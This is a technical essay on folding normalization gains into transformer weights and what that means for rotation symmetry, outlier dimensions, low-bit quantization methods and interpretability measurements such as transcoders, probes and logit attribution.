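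Work from 2026 builds on the same steps. *LIRQuant* (2026) absorbs the RMSNorm gains into the next matrices before adding its rotations, so that the model stays strictly equivalent. In *ConQuR*, Thrash, Abbasi and Kolouri (2026) choose the rotation to make normalized activations as even as possible across coordinates. When they quantized the weights and activations of Llama-3 70B to 4 bits, its average perplexity over three datasets rose from 6.19 to 13.26 with the random rotation of *QuaRot* and to 8.29 with theirs. These rotations leave the full-precision model's function unchanged, so the differences come only from how much error rounding causes in each basis.

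*Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* keeps the deletion method but accounts for both how much the activations vary along each direction and how sensitive the model's predictions are to it. With 30% pruning of Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity was 30 instead of 57.

*DOTRESIZE* (Verma, Murray and Duh, 2026) describes an extension from rotations to any invertible matrix $T$. It factors $T$ as $QU$, where $Q$ is a rotation and $U$ is triangular, then applies $Q$ before the norm and $U T^{-1}$ after it. Since $U T^{-1} = Q^{-1}$, the stream still only undergoes a rotation. The extension provides a way to derive a suitable rotation from a general matrix, but it does not add to the norm's symmetries.

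### Why the size of a gain is ambiguous

Folding moves all of a gain into the matrices that read it, but we could also move part of it, or move more than all of it. If we multiply $g_i$ by any nonzero number and divide column $i$ of every matrix that reads it by the same number, the function does not change. (With a norm bias, $b_i$ must change by the same factor as $g_i$.) These three versions of the earlier example are the same function:

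| Gains | Matrix | Gain times column length |
|---|---|---|
| $(0.5,\ 4)$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$ | 1.6 and 17.9 |
| $(1,\ 1)$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 8 \\ 1.5 & 16 \end{pmatrix}$ | 1.6 and 17.9 |
| $(5,\ 0.4)$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 20 \\ 0.3 & 40 \end{pmatrix}$ | 1.6 and 17.9 |

The second coordinate has the larger gain in the first row and the smaller gain in the last, but its effect on the layer's output is always about eleven times that of the first coordinate. This is because the effect depends on the product of the gain and the weight column.

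Duersch, Es-Sebbani and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Dense Structural Compression of Transformers via Gauge-Correct Channel Removal*, when trying to remove unimportant channels during training. The size of one factor is a poor guide to a channel's importance, because the other factor may compensate. Penalizing the product of the two is unstable, because the penalty shrinks each factor at a rate set by the other. Factors of 2 and 1 might become 1.9 and 0.8 after one step, and the smaller one reaches zero first. The researchers therefore penalize the two factors separately. For a given product, the total penalty is smallest when the two weighted sizes are equal, and either size then indicates how much the channel matters.

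Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, which weakens some of the evidence about trained gains. In the model of Qiu and colleagues, a gain of 0.004 makes dimension 304 small in the sublayer's input. But the dimension would still affect the sublayer at normal strength if column 304 of the sublayer's matrices were 250 times larger than the other columns. That seems unlikely, since weight decay discourages such large weights, but ruling it out requires checking the product of the gain and the column.

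The test in which Raman and colleagues replaced unusual gains with the average has a similar weakness. If they had first folded the LLaMA model's gains, every gain would have been 1, and replacing any of them with the average would have changed nothing. The damage they measured therefore depends partly on how training divided each product between the gain and the matrix. Setting a gain to zero avoids this problem because it removes the coordinate from the layer's input however the product is divided.

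This ambiguity is useful for quantization. Thrash and colleagues describe how an earlier method, SmoothQuant, rescales each coordinate to shift the difficulty of quantization from activations to weights. If a coordinate reaches 100 after the norm and the weights in its column reach only 1, dividing the gain by 10 and multiplying the column by 10 makes both maxima 10. The layer's output stays the same, but neither range is as extreme as that of the original activations. Folding is the special case in which the rescaling factor equals the gain.

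### Post-norm models

In a post-norm model like BERT, the next sublayer's matrices can absorb the gains as before, but the norm's output also goes along the skip path to the next addition, where there is no matrix to absorb them.

Wei and colleagues handle this with a method they call gamma migration. They first pull the gain out of the whole norm, including its bias:

$$g \odot N(x) + b = g \odot y, \qquad y = N(x) + \frac{b}{g}$$

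The sublayer reads $y$ and has $g$ folded into its input matrices. The skip path gets its own copy of the gain, so the next norm receives

$$g \odot y + \tilde F(y)$$

where $\tilde F$ is the sublayer with the folded matrices. Suppose that $y = (1, 1)$, $g = (0.5, 4)$ and the sublayer outputs $(1, 1)$. The correct sum is $(1.5, 5)$, but if we forgot the copy on the skip path, it would be $(2, 2)$, and the next norm would treat the two coordinates as equal.

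The copy adds no extra computation, since the model performs the same multiplication later. This lets the model quantize $y$ instead of the amplified $g \odot y$. Folding seems to make the weights little harder to quantize. Wei and colleagues compared the MLP input matrices of a fine-tuned BERT before and after 6-bit quantization. The cosine similarity was 99.95% in every layer without folding, and between 99.90% and 99.95% with it. Folding did not multiply large gains by unusually large weights, because the matrices had none at those coordinates.

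The copy on the skip path is an obstacle to rotation, though. It scales each dimension separately, but in a rotated basis it becomes the full matrix $R\,\text{diag}(g)\,R^\top$. The model would have to apply that matrix at run time, in the same place where Ashkboos and colleagues put their translation matrices. The problem comes from the gains, not the placement of the normalizer. The pseudocode from Ashkboos and colleagues applies each norm to the stream after the addition, as a post-norm model does, and the proof still works because no gains remain. *QuaRot* states that it assumes a pre-norm model.

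The skip path also makes the size of a gain more meaningful in BERT than in a pre-norm model. Rescaling one coordinate of the stored vector changes how much it contributes to the next root mean square, and adjusting the columns of the next matrices can't undo that. BERT's small gains at dimension 381 are therefore a property of its residual stream, whereas a small gain in LLaMA might only reflect how training split a product between the gain and the next weights.

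### Output norms

A gain in an output norm can't be folded into the weights before or after it. The write is $g \odot N(Wz)$, where $z$ is the input to the sublayer's last matrix $W$. Folding the gain into $W$ would apply it before normalization instead of after. If $Wz = (3, 4)$ and $g = (0.5, 4)$, the correct write is about $(0.42, 4.53)$. Multiplying by the gains before normalizing gives $(0.13, 1.41)$, which points in the right direction but is too short by a factor of 3.2. For $Wz = (4, 3)$ the factor would be 2.4, so no constant can correct the error on every token.

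The gain can't be folded into a later matrix either, because that matrix acts on the sum of the embedding and all the writes so far. Multiplying its $i$th column by $g_i$ would rescale everything in coordinate $i$, including writes from norms with different gains.

Rotating such a model therefore requires a new operation. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* shows that rotating $W$ alone does not preserve the function, since it produces $\text{diag}(g)\,R\,N(Wz)$ where the rotated stream needs

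$$R\,\big(g \odot N(Wz)\big) = \big(R\,\text{diag}(g)\big)\,N(Wz)$$

The full matrix $R\,\text{diag}(g)$ must replace the gains. In a 4,096-dimensional model, each output norm then has nearly 17 million numbers instead of 4,096. A typical layer has about $12d^2$ weights, so two such matrices would make it about a sixth larger. Models with norms on both sides of each sublayer, such as Gemma 3, have this problem only with the output gains, because the input gains fold normally.

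Rotation methods mostly avoid the problem by assuming a pre-norm model. No published method seems to rotate the residual stream of a model with output norms in this way. The closest case is Pavlov's work on Qwen3, a model with norms directly after the query and key matrices. These norms act on each attention head's queries and keys, not on the stream, but they also have a matrix before the normalizer and a gain after it.

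For each head, Pavlov finds a rotation $U$ aligned with the main directions of the head's queries or keys and multiplies the corresponding rows of the weight matrix by $U^\top$. The gains then become the full matrix $\text{diag}(\gamma)\,U$, which undoes the rotation before applying the original gains:

$$\text{diag}(\gamma)\,U\,N(U^\top y) = \gamma \odot N(y)$$

In full precision, the model's output scores changed by only about six parts in a million. With the weights of Qwen3-0.6B quantized to 2 bits, perplexity fell from 136.8 to 89.0. These results come from single runs on a short test text, and even the better 2-bit model is badly degraded, so they mainly show that the replacement works.

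Using the alternative matrix $U^\top \text{diag}(\gamma)\,U$ gave a perplexity of about 18,900. This matrix keeps the queries and keys in the rotated basis, but the next step in attention encodes each token's position by rotating pairs of coordinates, and this rotation does not commute with $U$. The result of an output norm on the residual stream must instead stay in the rotated basis to match the rest of the stream.

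If $R$ is a Hadamard matrix, the model can avoid storing a full matrix by applying the ordinary gains and then rotating the result with a fast algorithm. For 4,096 coordinates, this takes about 49,000 additions instead of 17 million multiplications. *QuaRot* already runs a transform of this kind inside each MLP.

Another option is to leave the stream unchanged and rotate only the input to each matrix at run time, as Pavlov's basic method does. This is exact in full precision whatever norms the model has, because the stored matrix contains the reverse rotation. It can still fail after quantization, as on Qwen3-0.6B, where it raised perplexity above ten million. Pavlov attributes this to how the query and key norms respond to uneven rounding errors. Because the stream stays in its original basis, this option also doesn't help methods that delete stream coordinates or store the stream in fewer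 bits.

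## What folding removes and what it leaves

Folding removes a pre-norm model's privileged basis in only one of the three senses. The equations no longer treat any coordinate of the residual stream specially, but the values in the outlier dimensions don't change. Folding also can't undo the effects of training with separate gains.

### The equations

With the gains folded away, the model's equations have rotation symmetry. *SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2024) describes folding as a way to make a pre-norm transformer rotation-invariant.

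*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to let many parties run a model together without any of them being able to collect all its weights. The method folds the gains into the next matrices, then repeatedly changes the basis of the stream with random transforms that cancel between neighbouring parts of the model. An extra matrix inside each norm allows some transforms that are not rotations. After 10,000 transforms, the perplexity of Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B had changed by less than 0.01 in 32-bit arithmetic.

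The symmetry covers only the residual stream, so the neurons inside each MLP keep their privileged basis.

The original and folded models compute the same function, but only the original has architectural privilege in its residual stream. In a pre-norm model, this kind of privilege therefore depends on how we write the function down, and we can learn little from it about what the model computes.

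### The stream and the sublayer's input

Folding an RMSNorm model does not change the embeddings, the matrices that write to the stream, or the output of any sublayer, so the stream's values and their kurtosis stay the same. Converting a LayerNorm model to RMSNorm also subtracts the mean from the stream, but this does not change the kurtosis because the standard formula already subtracts the mean.

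Folding changes the input to the sublayer's matrices from $g \odot N(h)$ to $N(h)$. Suppose a stream has 2,048 coordinates. One has the value 60 and a gain of 0.004, and the rest are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and have gains of 1. The last column of the table shows the results when a random rotation is applied after folding.

| | Original | Folded | Folded and rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
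| Model's output | Same | Same | Same |
| Form of the equations survives rotation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Largest value in the stream | 60 | 60 | About 6 |
| Kurtosis of the stream | About 830 | About 830 | About 3 |
| Kurtosis of the sublayer's input | About 3 | About 830 | About 3 |

Folding has made the outlier in the sublayer's input much larger, because the tiny gain no longer shrinks it there. The same would happen in the models Qiu and colleagues studied, where the outlier dimensions have tiny gains. McClendon and colleagues also found suppressed gains in their 51-million-parameter model, at several large coordinates, not just the most extreme one.

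Folding can also remove an outlier from a sublayer's input if the coordinate has an ordinary size in the stream and stands out only because its gain is very large. The outliers that Raman and colleagues traced to the gains of LLaMA models would disappear after folding. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) likewise attributes systematic outliers in Qwen to gains above 1. It found that gains often reach about 100 in models with softmax attention, compared with about 2 in models with linear attention. But a large gain singles out a coordinate only if the other gains are smaller, and these figures don't show how unequal the gains were.

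Two people measuring the input to the same layer of the same model can disagree about whether it has outliers if only one of them folded the gains first.

### The weight columns

The unevenness of the gains moves into the weights. In the example above, the outlier's column shrinks to 0.4% of its former length.

Much of what folding passes on may be a change of overall scale, which multiplies every column by the same factor and so singles out none of them. Srivastava and Kanan followed the gains of LLaMA-2 7B from layer to layer and found that about 99% of the dimensions share one rising trajectory. The other 1%, or roughly 40 of the 4,096 dimensions, depart from it and contribute most of the change in the gain vector's direction.

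But the columns are already uneven before folding. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, measured the columns of the query, key and value matrices in 11 models, as well as the rows of the attention output matrix, which write to the stream. They flagged any column or row whose length was more than four standard deviations above the mean. Their method has no folding step, so these should be the lengths of the stored weights. The table shows the number of layers in which some familiar coordinates were flagged:

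| Model and coordinate | Query | Key | Value | Attention output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, 2533 (of 32 layers) | 32 | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, 1512 (of 32 layers) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 32 |
| BERT-base, 381 (of 12 layers) | 7 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| BERT-base, 308 (of 12 layers) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Coordinate 2533 is one of the two that carry LLaMA2-7B's massive activations, and its query column is unusually long in every layer. The long columns partly compensate for the coordinate's gains if those are small, but if the gains are ordinary or large, attention reads the coordinate very strongly. The lengths of the folded columns would distinguish these cases, but Dewage and colleagues don't report them.

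### Rotating the folded model

Elhage and colleagues tested the symmetry on their trained single-scale model, which needed no folding. They generated a random rotation and multiplied it, or its inverse, into every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. This worsened the loss on average, but the changes were tiny compared with the baseline of about 3.02 nats and much smaller than the differences between random seeds.

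"Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream" tests whether rounding errors could explain the outliers. Floating-point numbers lose precision when a sum mixes very different magnitudes, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. If that were important, mixing the coordinates of a trained model should make it perform worse. It didn't, at least during inference, and models trained with rotations between the layers also performed as well as the baseline.

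*QuaRot* applies the same idea to ordinary pre-norm models by folding the gains first. In the tenth layer of LLaMA2-7B, the MLP's input has clear outliers before this treatment and none after. With weights, activations and stored keys and values in 4 bits, the model's perplexity was 6.10, compared with 5.47 at full precision. SmoothQuant, which rescales coordinates instead of mixing them, gave 83.12.

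Liu, Zhao and colleagues measured the kurtosis of the vectors that the same model's layers read from the stream. It exceeded 200 in many layers, and a random rotation lowered it to about 3 in all of them. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) use the crest factor, a vector's largest value divided by its root mean square. In their models, the crest factors of the inputs to linear layers were 7 to 47 without rotation and 3.5 to 3.9 after a full Hadamard rotation, which is about the value expected for a few thousand Gaussian numbers.

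The weights change too. *Rotate, Clip, and Partition* (2025) reports that the mean kurtosis of the weights in a key matrix of LLaMA-2 7B rose from about 1 to about 3.75 after folding and rotation. The comparison covers both steps together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

### The large direction survives

Rotation makes the outliers disappear from the coordinates, but the model still has them. If coordinate $i$ holds the value $a$, its part of the stream is $a\,e_i$, where $e_i$ is the unit vector along that coordinate. After rotation, it becomes $a\,R e_i$, which has the same length but usually has a small component in every coordinate. A Hadamard rotation of the example with 2,048 coordinates turns the value of 60 into

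$$\frac{60}{\sqrt{2048}} \approx 1.3$$

in each coordinate, which is easy to miss among values of around 1. But anyone who projects the rotated vector onto $R e_i$ gets 60 back.

Rotation also leaves the root mean square unchanged. If the original model uses the outlier to shrink the other coordinates through the normalizer, as Qiu and colleagues propose, the rotated model does the same.

Quantization results provide evidence that large directions still matter after rotation. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues tried 100 random rotations on LLaMA-2 7B with 4-bit weights and activations, average accuracy on reasoning tasks varied by up to 13 points. Accuracy was higher overall with random Hadamard matrices but still varied by up to 6 points.

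*DFRot* traces the advantage of Hadamard matrices to the few tokens with massive activations. The table gives perplexity with weights, activations and stored keys and values in 4 bits:

| Model | Random rotation | Hadamard rotation | Random, massive tokens in 16 bits | Hadamard, massive tokens in 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 7.96 | 6.27 | 6.17 | 6.17 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 10.54 | 8.20 | 7.83 | 7.82 |

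Keeping a few tokens in 16 bits, often fewer than one in a thousand, closed almost the entire gap. The spreading argument may explain this. A Hadamard rotation turns one huge coordinate into many values of equal magnitude, which a 4-bit grid can represent well. A general random rotation turns it into something like a Gaussian sample, with a few values nearly four times the typical size. In both cases, the token's ordinary values are small compared with what the massive one contributes to each coordinate. In LLaMA2-7B, a massive activation of 2,000 spread over 4,096 coordinates contributes about 31 in magnitude to each, whereas the median value was 0.2.

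How far the rotation spreads an outlier also matters. The *QuaRot* code has no ready-made Hadamard matrix for some layer widths, and one workaround is to rotate smaller blocks separately. Sathyanarayanan and Xu did this inside the MLPs of Qwen3-4B, using 19 blocks of 512 coordinates. The crest factor was still 7.0, and quantizing only the rotated activations in each layer to 4 bits raised perplexity from 7.35 to 10.3. Rotating a block of 512 shrinks an outlier by a factor of about 23, while rotating the full width of 9,728 would shrink it by a factor of about 99.

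### Folding is not the same as training without gains

A folded model has the same form as one trained without per-dimension gains, but its weights took a different path through training. Suppose that $W$ is a matrix that reads the norm's output, and $V = W\,\text{diag}(g)$ is its folded version. Column $i$ of $V$ is $v_i = g_i w_i$, so by the chain rule

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = g_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i}$$

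A gradient-descent step on $W$ with learning rate $\eta$ then moves the folded column by

$$\Delta v_i = g_i\,\Delta w_i = -\eta\,g_i^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i}$$

The gain is squared because it scales both the gradient and the resulting step. If we trained $V$ directly, the factor $g_i^2$ would be missing. The gains therefore give each column its own learning rate.

Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, which cancels the first factor of $g_i$ but not the second. Its step on $w_i$ is about the same size whatever the gain, so $v_i$ moves roughly in proportion to $g_i$. The table compares these speeds with those of a column whose gain is 1:

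| Gain | Gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.000016 | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 |

The gain is also trained, and each change in $g_i$ lengthens or shortens the whole folded column by $w_i\,\Delta g_i$. Training $V$ directly has no separate parameter for this kind of step. The relative learning rates also change throughout training as the gains change. Folding the final gains into the final weights gives the correct function, but training reached that function through all the earlier unequal steps.

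Kaul and colleagues used OrthoAdam to train both an RMSNorm model with per-dimension gains and a single-scale model. Folding the gains of the first model would give it the same equations as the second, but the kurtosis of its residual stream would remain 380.9, compared with 3.0 for the single-scale model.

Folding before training is another matter. As Long and colleagues note, absorbing the gains and then training the combined matrix is equivalent to removing the gains. If someone folds halfway through training, the gradients for all the other weights are unchanged at that moment, because the function is the same, and only the reading matrices start taking different steps. (Adam's running averages for those matrices would need rescaling as well.)

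It is unclear whether existing outliers would fade after folding. McClendon and colleagues studied what keeps large coordinates large in Pythia-410m by comparing the push from the loss on the weights that write to them with the pull of weight decay. The raw push was about 0.0001, far below the decay coefficient of 0.01, but Adam's rescaling raised it above 0.01. Folding doesn't change those weights, so Adam could keep sustaining the outliers after the gains are gone, though nobody seems to have tested this.

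### Where to measure activations

Interpretability researchers can record a pre-norm sublayer's input at three points: in the stream, after the normalizer, or after the gain. The choice matters for sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild an activation vector from a small number of learned directions. Training usually minimizes the squared error of the reconstruction. If $e_i$ now stands for the error at coordinate $i$ before the gain, the error after the gain is

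$$\sum_i g_i^2\,e_i^2$$

An autoencoder trained after the gain gives more weight to errors in coordinates with large gains. For a coordinate with a gain of 0.004, the same error adds 62,500 times as much to the squared-error loss before the gain as after it. An autoencoder trained before the gain may use much of its capacity on an outlier that barely affects the sublayer, but it will also describe more faithfully what the normalizer responds to.

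A transcoder is less sensitive to this. It learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so the gain does not weight its errors. Its first matrix can also absorb the gain, as the MLP's own matrix can. Folding can still affect training, for the same reason that gains affect the learning rate of columns.

Published transcoders differ in where they take their input. *Gemma Scope* (2024) folds the gains of the norm before each MLP into the MLP's input matrices and uses the vector just after the norm. Every input then has a length of exactly $\sqrt{d}$, which makes it easy to put all the data on one scale. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) also takes its inputs after LayerNorm. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses the residual stream before the MLP of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It discards the token that marks the start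 of each text because that token made training unstable. The instability probably came from the token's massive activation, which Raman and colleagues measured at about 300 in Llama 3.1 8B and which the normalizer would have limited to 64.

Such a transcoder needs the same kind of input it was trained on. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore loads folded model weights when it evaluates the Gemma Scope transcoders. With the original weights, the vector after the norm would include gains that were absent from the transcoders' training inputs.

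For a linear probe, which predicts some property from a weighted sum of activations, the activations before and after the gain contain the same information as long as no gain is zero. A weight of $w_i$ after the gain is equivalent to $w_i g_i$ before it. But probes usually have a penalty on large weights, which favors coordinates with large activations because they need smaller weights for the same effect. The gain can therefore change which coordinates a probe relies on. Comparing the probe's weights across coordinates is also risky, because the weights depend on the scale of the activations.

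Researchers who study the weights themselves should generally fold first. In the earlier folding example, the matrix has rows $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 4)$, and the gains are $(0.5, 4)$. The stored matrix responds most strongly to an input direction about 55 degrees from the first axis. For the folded matrix, that angle is 85 degrees, which is almost exactly along the second axis. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) folds the norm's gain and bias into the attention weights of CLIP, an image-and-text model, before breaking those weights into such directions. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) also folds before comparing attention heads.

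### Logit attribution

Logit attribution estimates how much each part of a model contributes to a token's score (its logit) by taking the dot product of that part's output to the residual stream and the token's unembedding vector. The model applies the final norm before the unembedding, so the calculation has to include the norm's gains, which folding multiplies into the unembedding.

Folding leaves the normalizer's scale, which differs from token to token. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) points out that this scale affects all the inputs to a given reader equally, so it doesn't change their ranking. But it makes the strength of a path through several layers uncertain, because each layer has its own scale.

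Removing a component also changes the scale. If a component writes only the value of 60 in the 2,048-coordinate example, and the token's unembedding vector is zero at that coordinate, attribution with a fixed scale gives the component no effect. But removing it would shrink the root mean square and multiply every other contribution to the score by about 1.66. Changes of scale like this cause the large attribution errors that Baroni and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small. After ordinary fine-tuning, the average error was still 58% of the average true effect, and folding alone would not have reduced it. The error fell to zero once they replaced the norms with linear operations.

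Models with output norms need a further correction, because the gain acts on each write before it reaches the stream. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) rebuilt the attention output of OLMo models by summing the contributions of separate heads. Without the output norm, the total was 3.05 times the correct value. Multiplying each contribution by the gain and dividing by the token's root mean square brought the ratio to 0.9999. The divisor varies by token, so this result is consistent with the finding that no fixed weight matrix can absorb an output gain. For Llama 3.1, a pre-norm model, the ratio was 1.0008 without any correction.

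### When a coordinate is a meaningful unit

The equations of a folded pre-norm model give no reason to interpret stream coordinates one at a time, so any reason has to come from the trained model. An outlier dimension can be worth interpreting individually because it stands out from random directions on nearly any text, but the other coordinates each require separate evidence.

Which coordinates stand out also depends on the training run. In Pythia-410m, McClendon and colleagues found that the three largest coordinates at the token with the massive activation were already the top three after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps. The largest coordinates also stayed the same across ten unrelated passages. But other random seeds produce different outliers, so a claim about coordinate 357 may hold for one trained copy of a model but not for the architecture in general.

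Even a stable outlier may be only part of the group of coordinates that matters. McClendon and colleagues removed large coordinates one at a time and measured the gradient flowing back to the token. The gradient depended on the token's overall root mean square, and the largest coordinate fit the same pattern as the other large ones. Removing it changed the root mean square by only about 5%. In another experiment, they enlarged either that coordinate alone or the top 16 together, raising the root mean square by the same amount. Further training removed 73% of the excess when they had enlarged the single coordinate and 71% when they had enlarged all 16. To understand what regulates the size of the stream, we therefore need to consider the large coordinates as a group.

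Other important directions don't line up with coordinates. Guda starts from the unembedding vector of the token that a model predicts and sorts the remaining directions by how much the stream varies along them across prompts. Scrambling the directions with the most variation changed the output after 1.17 tokens on average, compared with 22.86 for a random set of directions. Guda calls this structure privileged too, although it has no fixed coordinates. Rotating the stream and the unembedding together would leave all its angles unchanged.

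If zeroing coordinate 2533 changes a model's behaviour, one control is to remove equally large components along random directions. Another is to replace the coordinate with its average, as suggested earlier for BERT. If the coordinate still has a distinctive effect, it is reasonable to study it as a unit. In a rotated copy of the model, the same unit is the direction $R e_{2533}$, and examining single coordinates would not reveal it.
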